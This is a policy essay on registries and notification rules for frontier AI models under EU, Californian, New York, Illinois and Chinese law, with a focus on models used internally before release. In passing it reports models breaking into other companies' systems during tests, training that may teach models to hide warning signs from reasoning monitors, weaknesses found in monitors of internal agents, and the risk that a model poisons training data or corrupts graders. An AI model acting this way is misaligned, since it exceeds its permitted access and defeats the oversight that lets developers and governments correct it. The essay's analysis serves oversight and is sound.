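If a company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market, it is odd that it must give notice months earlier. The European Commission deals with this by looking at the company's intentions. When the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, it expected notice within two weeks from any developer that had trained, was training or was planning to train a high-risk model "with a view to" placing it on the market afterwards. A developer could challenge that reading in court, relying mainly on Article 2(8).

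Even if this reading is correct, an intention is hard for an outsider to check. Suppose the developer in the example trains its model for internal research and decides only on day 200 to sell it in Europe. By the same logic, its notice would be due by day 214, six days before release. A company that wanted to delay its notice could put off the decision, or at least put off writing it down.

### Documents that come after the notice

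Besides the notice, the Act requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. A developer has to hand this over only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. The guidelines apply this requirement to models placed on the market, so it adds little while a model is still being trained.

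The AI Office gets a fuller account through the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with high-risk models give the AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company manages severe risks in general, and a model report, which covers the risks of one model and what the company has done about them. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or about day 220 in the example. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the model report requirement, and Meta didn't sign. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own measures to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information.

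Companies send notices, frameworks, model reports and incident reports through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The public is supposed to see one result, a list of high-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. In early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, the Commission did not appear to have published the list. Without it, outsiders have no official way to tell which developers have notified the Commission and which models are missing.

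### What has changed since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

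The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but a later report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

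The missing summaries suggest that developers may also be late to notify the government about models in training. More than 30 companies had still not published a summary, even though anyone can see whether they have, and a late notice is much harder to spot. But the duty to publish summaries starts at a far lower level of compute than the duty to notify, so many of these companies may be small firms that will never train a frontier model.

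Evidence from the largest developers is somewhat better. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so just before the Commission gained the power to fine them. This shows that the companies will tell the Commission when something has gone wrong and is about to become public, but it is weaker evidence that they report new training runs on time.

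### When each rule would first inform a government

The table applies several rules to the same model. It assumes that the developer intends from the start to sell the model in Europe, finishes its compute estimate on day 0 and uses the full time allowed. The release-day rule requires a report when the developer releases the model to the public. The 30-day rule uses the same period as the window for US government testers, but makes it mandatory.

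| Rule | Government first informed | Training compute already spent | Days of internal use already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule, counting from the estimate | Day 14 | 12% | 0 |
| EU threshold, counting from the actual crossing | Day 24 | 20% | 0 |
| Two weeks after crossing 10^26 FLOP | Day 114 | 95% | 0 |
| Two weeks after training ends | Day 134 | 100% | 4 |
| 30 days before release | Day 190 | 100% | 60 |
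| Release-day report | Day 220 | 100% | 90 |

Under the EU rule, a government would learn of the model 176 days earlier than under the 30-day rule and 206 days earlier than from the release-day report. A company that finished its estimate a month before training would have to notify earlier, 16 days before the run began. Without the duty to look ahead, the EU deadline would be only ten days later in this case, because the run passes the threshold so quickly. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, looking ahead would bring the deadline forward by 100 days, from day 114 to day 14.

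Both rules tied to release miss the first two months of internal use. If the company found the model so useful in-house that it delayed the release by a year, both rules would miss that additional year too. If the company never released the model, neither rule would ever require a notice. California tries to fill part of this gap with separate reports on the risks of internal use.

The two-week allowance is harmless when the trigger comes early in development, but too long for later triggers. In the example, if notice is due two weeks after training ends, staff will already have been using the model for four days by the deadline. A trigger at the end of training or at first internal use would need a deadline of a day or two, or a rule requiring notice beforehand.

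### Whether an early notice is worth having

On day 14 the developer can't yet tell whether its model will be able to find security flaws in banking software, so critics can fairly ask what an official should do with the notice. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. An official who treated a compute figure as a measure of danger would be acting too early. Officials could also miss the few notices that matter among the many about ordinary models.

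An early notice can be brief and incomplete, and the developer can add to it as it learns more. Meanwhile, the government can do the slow work that doesn't depend on the model's abilities, such as finding testers with the right security clearance, setting up hardware and agreeing on how to handle the weights. It is hard to do all this within a 30-day window and still leave time for the tests. It is also best to check a company's protection against theft before there are weights to steal.

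I find the reply persuasive as far as the first notice goes.

It depends, though, on the later information arriving, and the EU rule is weaker on this than its early deadline suggests. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to write again when training ends, when a test produces a worrying result or when staff start using the model. New versions from the same developer don't require a new notice either. The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, but it may hear nothing between day 14 and the model report around day 220 unless it asks or the developer volunteers information.

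Anthropic's Mythos shows that a compute figure alone would be of little help. In May 2026 company representatives briefed the Commission on the model's hacking abilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Whether Anthropic had also filed a notice under Article 52 is not public. If it had, officials would have learned from the two required items that a very large model existed, but nothing about how well it could find security flaws.

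The twice-yearly review that McKernon and colleagues proposed would be too slow for a model in training. The model in the example goes from first computation to public release in just over seven months, so a check at six months would come after staff had been using it for about 50 days.

Updates tied to events would work better. A developer could send the two-item notice before training and a second notice just before first internal use. The second would include the test results so far and describe who will use the model and for what. In the example, the government would hear by day 14 and again by day 130, which leaves 90 days before release. If the company cancelled the run, it could close the entry with one line. Keeping the first notice separate from the heavier safety duties would make false alarms little burden for everyone. The second notice is harder to put into law, because legislators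 would have to define when testing an unfinished model becomes using it.

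## Reporting models that a company uses internally before release

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's documents show only that METR, an outside evaluator, had the model three weeks before release, so staff may have had it for longer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) compiles these dates from the developers' own publications.

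Three models are a small sample, and outsiders know the dates only because the companies chose to publish them. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, but that it could grow again because a company whose new model speeds up its own research may prefer to keep it from rivals. Some models, like Mythos Preview, may never have a general release.

A reporting requirement that starts at release gives officials no information about a model during the weeks or months when only the company's staff can use it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do in that period.

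### What can go wrong inside the company

Theft is a weaker argument for special rules than it looks, though it is the most obvious danger. Delaney and colleagues think a model in internal use is no easier for outside hackers to steal than one on public sale, and may be harder. They worry more about insiders, because some employees may have access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals and filters that customers get. An employee who copied those weights could take the company's most capable model, and the company could not switch the copy off.

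Models used inside a company can also have far more access than a customer's chatbot, including to the company's code, training systems, safety tests and security controls. A model that pursued its own aims, or that an employee had tampered with, could poison the training data for the next model or corrupt the automated graders that evaluate that model. Models sometimes exceed the access their developers intended, as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

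The defenses have known weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning. Monitors check that reasoning for signs of trouble, and such training may teach a model to leave those signs out. Mythos Preview was one of the models affected, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the mistake had changed the model's reasoning.

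The third danger is that models speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Research as a whole may speed up by much less, since experiments also need chips and time. Still, a company could build several generations of models, each helping with the next, while outsiders saw only the oldest. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, raised this concern in its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and also warned that a few people in control of such models could gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing.

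A single notice would help most against theft, because officials could then check the company's security. It would help less with agents' access or automated research. A company can give its agents new permissions and tasks every week, so officials need regular reports on both.

### What California requires

SB 53 treats internal use separately from release. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, so the law can cover the company before the model is finished. A frontier developer that also meets the law's $500 million revenue test is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

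Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

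The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition explicitly covers risk from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

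To "deploy" a model, however, means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Use by the company's own staff therefore never triggers the transparency report. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't trigger the report either. Sharing it with selected customers probably does. If so, and if Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to issue a report when its cybersecurity partners got the model in April, even though the public couldn't use it.

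Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the framework describes general procedures and doesn't have to name any specific model. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework.

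The only regular report on internal use goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

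Legislators had originally planned to make more of this public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What the summaries can leave out

SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to list its unreleased models, give their names or training compute, or say when staff began using them. It also doesn't have to report how many agents are running or what they can access. A company with five unreleased models could apparently send one general page about its internal risks, and after a year of such filings the office might still not know how many models the company had.

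The word "any" creates another gap, because a company that made no assessment during a quarter arguably has nothing to summarize. The framework narrows this gap, since the company has to describe in it how it assesses internal risks and then do what it described. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides how often to assess them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break that rule by claiming that its summary covers every model when it leaves one out, but it doesn't have to make that claim.

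The quarterly schedule is also slow compared with the gaps at the start of this section. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. If internal use starts at a random point in the filing cycle of about 91 days, there is only a 46% chance that a filing date falls within those 42 days. For a three-week gap, the chance is 23%. The hypothetical model in the previous section goes into internal use on day 130 and reaches the public on day 220. If its developer had filed a summary on day 129, the next would be due on the day of release.

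Delaney and colleagues propose a faster schedule. A developer would send a full update within 14 days whenever a change seriously undermined its previous argument that internal use was safe, for example because staff had started using a much more capable model. Developers would still report quarterly, in case many small changes added up to a large one. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview from its first day of internal use, the report would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the announcement.

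Unlike SB 53, Europe's Code of Practice calls for companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But companies give this description in the model report, which isn't due until the model goes on the market.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies choosing their own risk practices and disclosing the evidence behind them. The state's legislators did not set out to create a registry. Short summaries are a defensible start on generating that evidence, but they would be of little use to an official trying to work out which model an emergency order should name.

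### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied much of SB 53, including its thresholds and release-day report. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois governor signed that state's act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

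New York and Illinois require the same summaries of internal-use assessments as California, but they give the developer less control over the timing. In both states, a developer needs the agency's approval to use a schedule other than quarterly, while California doesn't require anyone's agreement. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, describes all three laws as requiring the summaries quarterly or on another agreed schedule, which doesn't match California's text.

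New York and Illinois also have a requirement that looks more like registration. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, a company can't avoid it by not releasing its model. New York can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

The required contents are about the company, though. Under the New York law, the developer gives its business names, its addresses, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. The contacts could be valuable in an emergency. Both laws require the developer to renew the statement when ownership of "the frontier model" changes, although the New York list does not require it to say which models it owns. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

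| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who decides on a different schedule | Developer | Developer asks, office must agree | Developer proposes, agency must agree |
| Disclosure statement about the company | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Explicit duty to list models | No | No | No |
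| Explicit power to pass the summaries to other authorities | No | Yes | No |

The two agencies may be able to close the gap themselves. Under both laws, the disclosure statement must contain all the information the agency requires, so a form with a line for each frontier model, released or not, might be enough. A developer could object that the legislature had already listed what belongs in the statement. New York's office could answer that objection more easily, because its law also lets it adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. If it used that power, New York could have a basic model registry without a new law.

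Illinois's law sets no separate start date for internal-use summaries, so they appear to be due from 2027, but developers don't need a safety framework there until 2028. Until then, Illinois would receive summaries of assessments that its own law gave companies little reason to carry out. This may not matter in practice, since large developers already need a framework in California. From 2028, independent auditors will also check each year whether developers comply with the section of the law that requires the summaries.

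### Reporting how AI is used to develop AI

In 2026 several groups proposed that developers report how far they had automated their own research. The most detailed plan is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on ARI's disclosure framework in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

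ARI models its plan on the rules for publicly traded companies, which report to investors every quarter and file again soon after a major event. An AI developer would send the government a confidential quarterly report on the automation of its research. It would also have to report any material shift within four business days of discovering it. The plan covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike SB 53, it has no revenue test.

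The reports would be based on figures that an examiner can check against records. The main figure is the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. Another is the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. A company could add its own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

Suppose a company reported that agents working alone used 15% of its research compute in one quarter and 40% in the next, while the share of their work that people checked fell from 20% to 2%. An official could notice this change without understanding the research. The developer would also have to show whether human review was still effective, for instance whether reviewers could step in before an agent's work went into wider use, and whether the work arrived slowly enough for them to judge it.

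ARI argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so such reporting will be harder to set up if a government waits. People disagree about whether automated research will lead to runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. ARI also argues that regular figures would help settle the question, which should appeal to skeptics.

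California may be the first to act. In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. The panel, which included Hadfield, also recommended that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design AI and order emergency shutdowns. Legislators can't introduce bills based on these recommendations until they return on December 7. About a week before the panel's recommendations, the Carnegie report had said that California would need to respond to the possibility of fully automated AI research.

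The panel would measure an amount, at least as CalMatters describes it, while ARI wants a share. A company that doubled its stock of chips would double the amount without automating a larger share of its work. Officials would need both figures, because a small share of a very large total can still be a lot of unsupervised research. They would also need a rule for mixed cases, such as an engineer who directs ten agents and checks on them twice a day. ARI would let the regulator set such rules.

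The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and that companies publish relevant information voluntarily in the meantime.

None of this replaces a list of models, because a report on compute could show a jump in automation without identifying the model responsible. ARI partly makes up for this by defining deployment to include internal use, so government examiners could test unreleased models too. A simpler addition would be to have the quarterly report list the models that do most of the autonomous work.

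### Trade secrets, cost and the meaning of "use"

Companies have good reasons to be careful about this information. Charnock and colleagues accept that competitors could use details of internal models to learn about a new training run long before release, or to see where a company uses AI in its work and how it divides its computing power. A public report that a company had moved much of its compute into automated research could also push its rivals to do the same. Security details could help a thief or a misbehaving model.

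Their main reply is to give the public a short summary and the regulator the sensitive details. Delaney and colleagues would put material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Companies have also already published more than this objection implies, including OpenAI's use of Codex in training and Anthropic's productivity figure. Confidentiality addresses the concern about competitors reasonably well, provided the government can keep the reports safe. Charnock and colleagues admit that it can't remove a company's fear that the regulator will dislike what it reads, but reporting would be of little use if the regulator never learned anything unwelcome.

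The staff time and money required are harder to judge, because Charnock and colleagues did not estimate them. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models. After that, it could reuse test results and documents it already produces. Running demanding benchmarks on every internal version would be expensive, so they suggest doing it after major updates or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues would let a company concentrate on its riskiest internal model and largely repeat its last report if little had changed.

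If Charnock and colleagues are right about the inventory, cost is a weak objection to a registry. A company has to know which models it is using before it can assess their risks, and once it has that list, sending a copy to the government costs almost nothing. Assessing the models is the expensive part, and separate rules could cover that.

The most serious difficulty is defining "use". SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company but doesn't define "extensively". *AI Behind Closed Doors* defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out a model that does sensitive work inside the company but is also available to customers. They would base the definition on the task instead, so that it covers any model that does "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training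 data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems.

The task-based definition is too broad for a registry. A developer may use dozens of old, weak models to sort data or grade answers, and listing them all would make the important one hard to find. The exclusive definition is too narrow because a company could let one customer try the model and say it was no longer exclusively internal. A rule that combines parts of both could require a company to give notice before a frontier model that the public can't yet use does its first privileged task. If the company later gave its staff a version of a public model without the usual safeguards, it could add a line to the existing entry.

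Some cases would still be hard. Developers often train their internal models continuously, and may try out an unfinished copy on real code to see how good it is. A company that wanted to delay its notice could call months of useful work a test. The task-based part of the rule helps because an examiner can ask whether the company kept the results. If engineers merged code the model wrote into the training system, the model was doing work, even if the company called it a test.

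Anthropic's practice suggests that companies can find a workable point at which to report a model. It held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before making the model widely available to staff, and it later published the date an early version became available. A company that can schedule a safety review before internal use can send a notice at the same time.

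## Deciding what the record contains and who may read it

A field belongs in the record if some official would act differently depending on what the developer writes in it. McKernon and colleagues apply much the same test, and would leave out anything they can't clearly link to one of the registry's purposes. Every extra field takes the developer time to fill in and adds to the information a thief could steal.

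### The fields and the decisions they serve

Officials need the names of the developer and a responsible person so they know whom to call and whom to serve with an order. In company registers, each company already names an agent who can accept legal papers. McKernon and colleagues would also ask for an address, a business or tax number and emergency contact details. They list a dozen more items as optional, including board members, insurance, foreign ownership and major customers.

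A model identifier specifies which model a rule or order applies to. It is most useful when the record also names the parent model, the one the developer built from, because officials can then look up everything built on a model if testers find a hidden flaw in it. McKernon and colleagues give every version a unique name and a family, but their list has no field for the parent. Adding that one field would connect a model to those that other companies built from its weights, which the family wouldn't do because it is the developer's own grouping.

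Compute, parameters and the amount of training data help settle whether the law covers the model. An official who has all three can also check them against each other with the standard formula for training compute. McKernon and colleagues want compute and parameters to within 10% and tokens to within 5%, which is much tighter than the 30% the EU allows for compute. For the kind of data, the developer would tick categories such as text, labeled images of people, genetic data or the toxicity of chemicals. A tick beside genetic data tells the office to find testers who know biology. McKernon and colleagues would not ask at first where the data came from or who owns the copyright, because they expect companies to fight that hard. (Their own summary of the proposal nevertheless lists "provenance" among the contents.)

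Their list includes the deployment date but not the training dates, which makes sense for a registry that developers join just before deployment. For a model still inside the company, the office can use the start date and expected end date of training to plan when to have testers ready.

Test results help officials decide which models to examine first. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer would have to share the methods and results of any tests it had run, including successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but wouldn't have to run any particular test. A blank under biology could therefore mean that the model knew little biology or that nobody had tested it, so the form should require the developer to write "not tested" where that is the case.

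McKernon and colleagues would have developers explain how they protect the weights, data and source code, and what they monitor after release. An official can use these explanations to judge whether to press for better protection before more people get access. McKernon and colleagues also want a few sentences in plain language on what the model does and is for. For an unreleased model, the office would need to know how the company uses it internally, because a model that edits the company's training code deserves more attention than one that drafts emails.

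Officials can tell from the status field how much time they have. McKernon and colleagues distinguish between models on the market and models withdrawn from it. A registry that covers unreleased models needs finer categories: planned, in training, in internal use, shared with selected partners, released, withdrawn with the weights kept, and deleted.

The 2024 list could omit its section on architecture, the model's internal design. Developers would report the general type and the number and kinds of layers, among other things. McKernon and colleagues admit that regulators would struggle to interpret or verify this information and that developers might keep it vague. It is also hard to think of a decision that would depend on the number of layers. McKernon and colleagues are more cautious about hardware. They ask for the total capacity of the computing clusters and the names of any cloud providers,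 but not for the sites, since an address would help a saboteur. The revoked Biden order usefully went further than their list by requiring developers to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, as Convergence Analysis reported.

### A specimen record

The record below is for the model from the earlier examples, which trains for 120 days and goes into internal use on day 130. Here the model is called Heron and its developer Larkfield AI, both invented names, and training starts on March 1, 2027. Larkfield files this version on July 9, just before its staff start using the model. Registry staff can read the confidential fields, but only a few named officials can read the restricted ones, which the office stores separately.

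| Field | Entry | Who may read it | When to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI, Inc.; business number and address | Public | Within 14 days of a change |
| Responsible person | Head of model operations and a deputy; phone answered day and night | Confidential | Same day |
| Model identifier | Heron, no. 2027-031 | Confidential until release, then public | Never changes |
| Parent model | None; an older Larkfield model wrote some of the training data | Confidential | When the developer adds a version |
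| Versions in use | Heron-S, for all staff; Heron-H, without refusals, for 12 security researchers | Confidential | Before anyone uses a new version |
| Status | Internal use from July 9, 2027 | Confidential until release, then public | Before each change |
| Training dates | March 1 to June 29, 2027 | Confidential | At the start and end |
| Size and compute | 2 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active for each token; 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Confidential | When either grows by 20% |
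| Data | 36 trillion tokens of text, code and images; no genetic data | Confidential | With size and compute |
| Test results | Broke into 14 of 20 practice networks; biology not tested | Restricted | After each major test; within two days if serious |
| Safeguards | Logs of all agent activity; two people must approve any copying of weights | Restricted | Before the developer weakens any of them |
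| Uses | Writing code and running training experiments; 900 staff, up to 20,000 agents | Confidential | Every three months |
| Holders of the weights | Larkfield and one named cloud provider | Restricted | Before anyone else gets a copy |

Larkfield would also confirm the whole record twice a year, to catch changes that nobody reported at the time. McKernon and colleagues propose both this schedule and the 20% margin. An official can check the compute figure by multiplying 6 by the 5 × 10^11 active parameters and the 3.6 × 10^13 training tokens. This gives 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves a tenth of the total for post-training, a plausible share.

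The public sees almost nothing of this record before release. McKernon and colleagues want a public search page where customers can check whether a developer has registered a particular model. If Heron appeared there in July, rivals would learn that a new model was coming. Customers would not need to check then, because nobody outside the company can use Heron yet. The company's name can be public from the start, as it will be in New York.

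Officials would need a few facts beyond those in this form to carry out a shutdown. A developer that knows its own model could fill in the form in an afternoon if it already has the test results, as it should.

### China's filing system

China has the largest working registry. It began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app's users see next. According to Convergence Analysis, a provider whose algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilize people must file its name, the field of use and a self-assessment report within 10 days of publication. The government later extended the filing requirement to tools that generate voices, text, images or video, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots.

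Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. They must also file when they change or cancel a service, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) explains.

In addition to the algorithm filing, the government runs a two-tier register of generative AI services. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office. Applications for services that use the provider's own model then go to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, for filing. A company that only calls a model someone else has already filed, for example through a programming interface, registers its app with the local office.

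The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on November 20. By October 31, providers had filed 1,245 services nationally and registered 955 apps or features locally. The national total was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). In September and October 2026, providers filed 133 new services, about two a day. Three of the new services run on mobile phones, and one imitates human interaction.

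ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that these totals match neither the number of models developed in China nor the number of companies. Whether a filing is required depends on influence on the public rather than compute, so a modest chatbot can need one just as a frontier model does.

The regulator publishes information about individual filed services as well as the totals. Apps already online must also display the name of the filed model they use and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on their product page, so users can see which model underlies a product. McKernon and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a unique identifier that developers could embed in their products. App stores can also use the Chinese filing numbers. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings to its store during a government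 campaign that began in April 2026, according to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026). In the campaign's first stage, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products. Missing filings were one target among several, so the figure doesn't show how many products were unregistered.

The system, despite its size, would not reveal an unreleased model. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research, development and companies' use of AI that doesn't reach the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a frontier model for its own research for a year without filing anything under these rules. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* recounts that an earlier draft was wider, applying to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. The final version dropped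 "develops", but even the draft had required a public service.

A filing is also weak evidence that a service is safe. In 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that were already on the register. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labeling or use of training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Many companies also thought they didn't need to register an app because the developer of the underlying model had filed the model. The bureau reminded them that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove a service is secure.

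### Registering models that leave China

On October 16, 2026, China began a separate registration for technology exports. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national list of banned and restricted exports. Companies had until November 15 to comment, and until the final list takes effect, they must register any export of these technologies in advance. ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), found no earlier revision of the list with such an interim registration, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

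The draft covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have met the compute test by October 20, while four had met the parameter test. A registry that used only the American compute threshold would therefore have left out all four.

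A company must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The form has fields for the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk adds that the form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open publication and code sharing within a corporate group.

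Unlike the filing system, this registration could cover an unreleased model, but only if the model crosses the border. Companies also decide for themselves whether an export falls under the rule. The ministry said the planned controls would not cover technology that is already public, or letting foreigners use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface, in answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

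A Chinese laboratory with an unreleased frontier model must therefore file if it builds a public chatbot on the model, and register if it licenses the weights to a foreign partner. Neither system requires it to tell anyone about a model that only its own engineers in China use.

### Who may read the record

Hadfield and colleagues would put an American registry in a secure office inside an existing department, and suggest Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. McKernon and colleagues would have the government run the registry itself, outsourcing as little as possible, so that officials build expertise. They cite Boeing crashes that investigators blamed partly on the aviation regulator letting the company certify some of its own work.

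Other agencies will have good reasons to read the entries. An export-control officer might want to know who holds a model's weights, and a health agency might want the biology results. A second agency can also find problems, as the Chinese police did when they inspected companies that had already completed their filings. But each additional copy of the record makes a leak more likely. It would be safer for one office to keep the record and for other agencies to request particular entries for a stated purpose.

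Three US states will collect internal-use summaries, but only New York explicitly lets officials share them, so each state's office could hold some of the information without being sure it may share it with the others. A federal registry could solve this by giving each state access to the entries for companies covered by its law. Without one, the other two legislatures would be wise to give their officials the same power to share as New York's.

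Sharing with allies is harder, because an ally's own companies may compete with the developer. McKernon and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material, which is mostly restricted to authorized staff and member states. They also suggest that countries recognize each other's registrations, so that a developer files only once. For unreleased models, governments could start by sharing the identifier, the status and an official contact, so that an ally knows a model exists and whom to ask about it. They could then share test results case by case, for instance when a model has found flaws in software that both countries use.

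The registry also needs protection from public-records requests. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but officials may have to defend each refusal in court. A clear exemption in the registry law, like California's for internal-use summaries, would make developers more willing to write frankly. It should cover the contents of entries but not the work of the office. The office can safely publish how many models are registered, how many filings were late and how often other agencies asked to see an entry.

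### The registry as a target for spies

Governments have a poor record of keeping secrets of this kind. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees, discovered a breach affecting 22.1 million records. McKernon and colleagues cite the breach as a warning and attribute it to a group based in China. They also cite a nun and two pacifists who got into a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours.

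Developers already hold everything in the record, so a spy could try to steal it from them. A registry adds to the risk mainly by putting the information in one place. One break-in could reveal every unreleased frontier model in the country, along with its test results and which companies hold its weights. A foreign intelligence service could then pick the model most worth stealing.

Both the 2023 and the 2024 proposals keep the weights out of the registry. This is the most important protection, because someone who stole the whole database still couldn't run any of the models. Leaving out fields that officials don't need for any decision also helps, but this has limits, because the test results and the description of safeguards are among the most useful entries to an official and, for the same reasons, the most useful to a thief.

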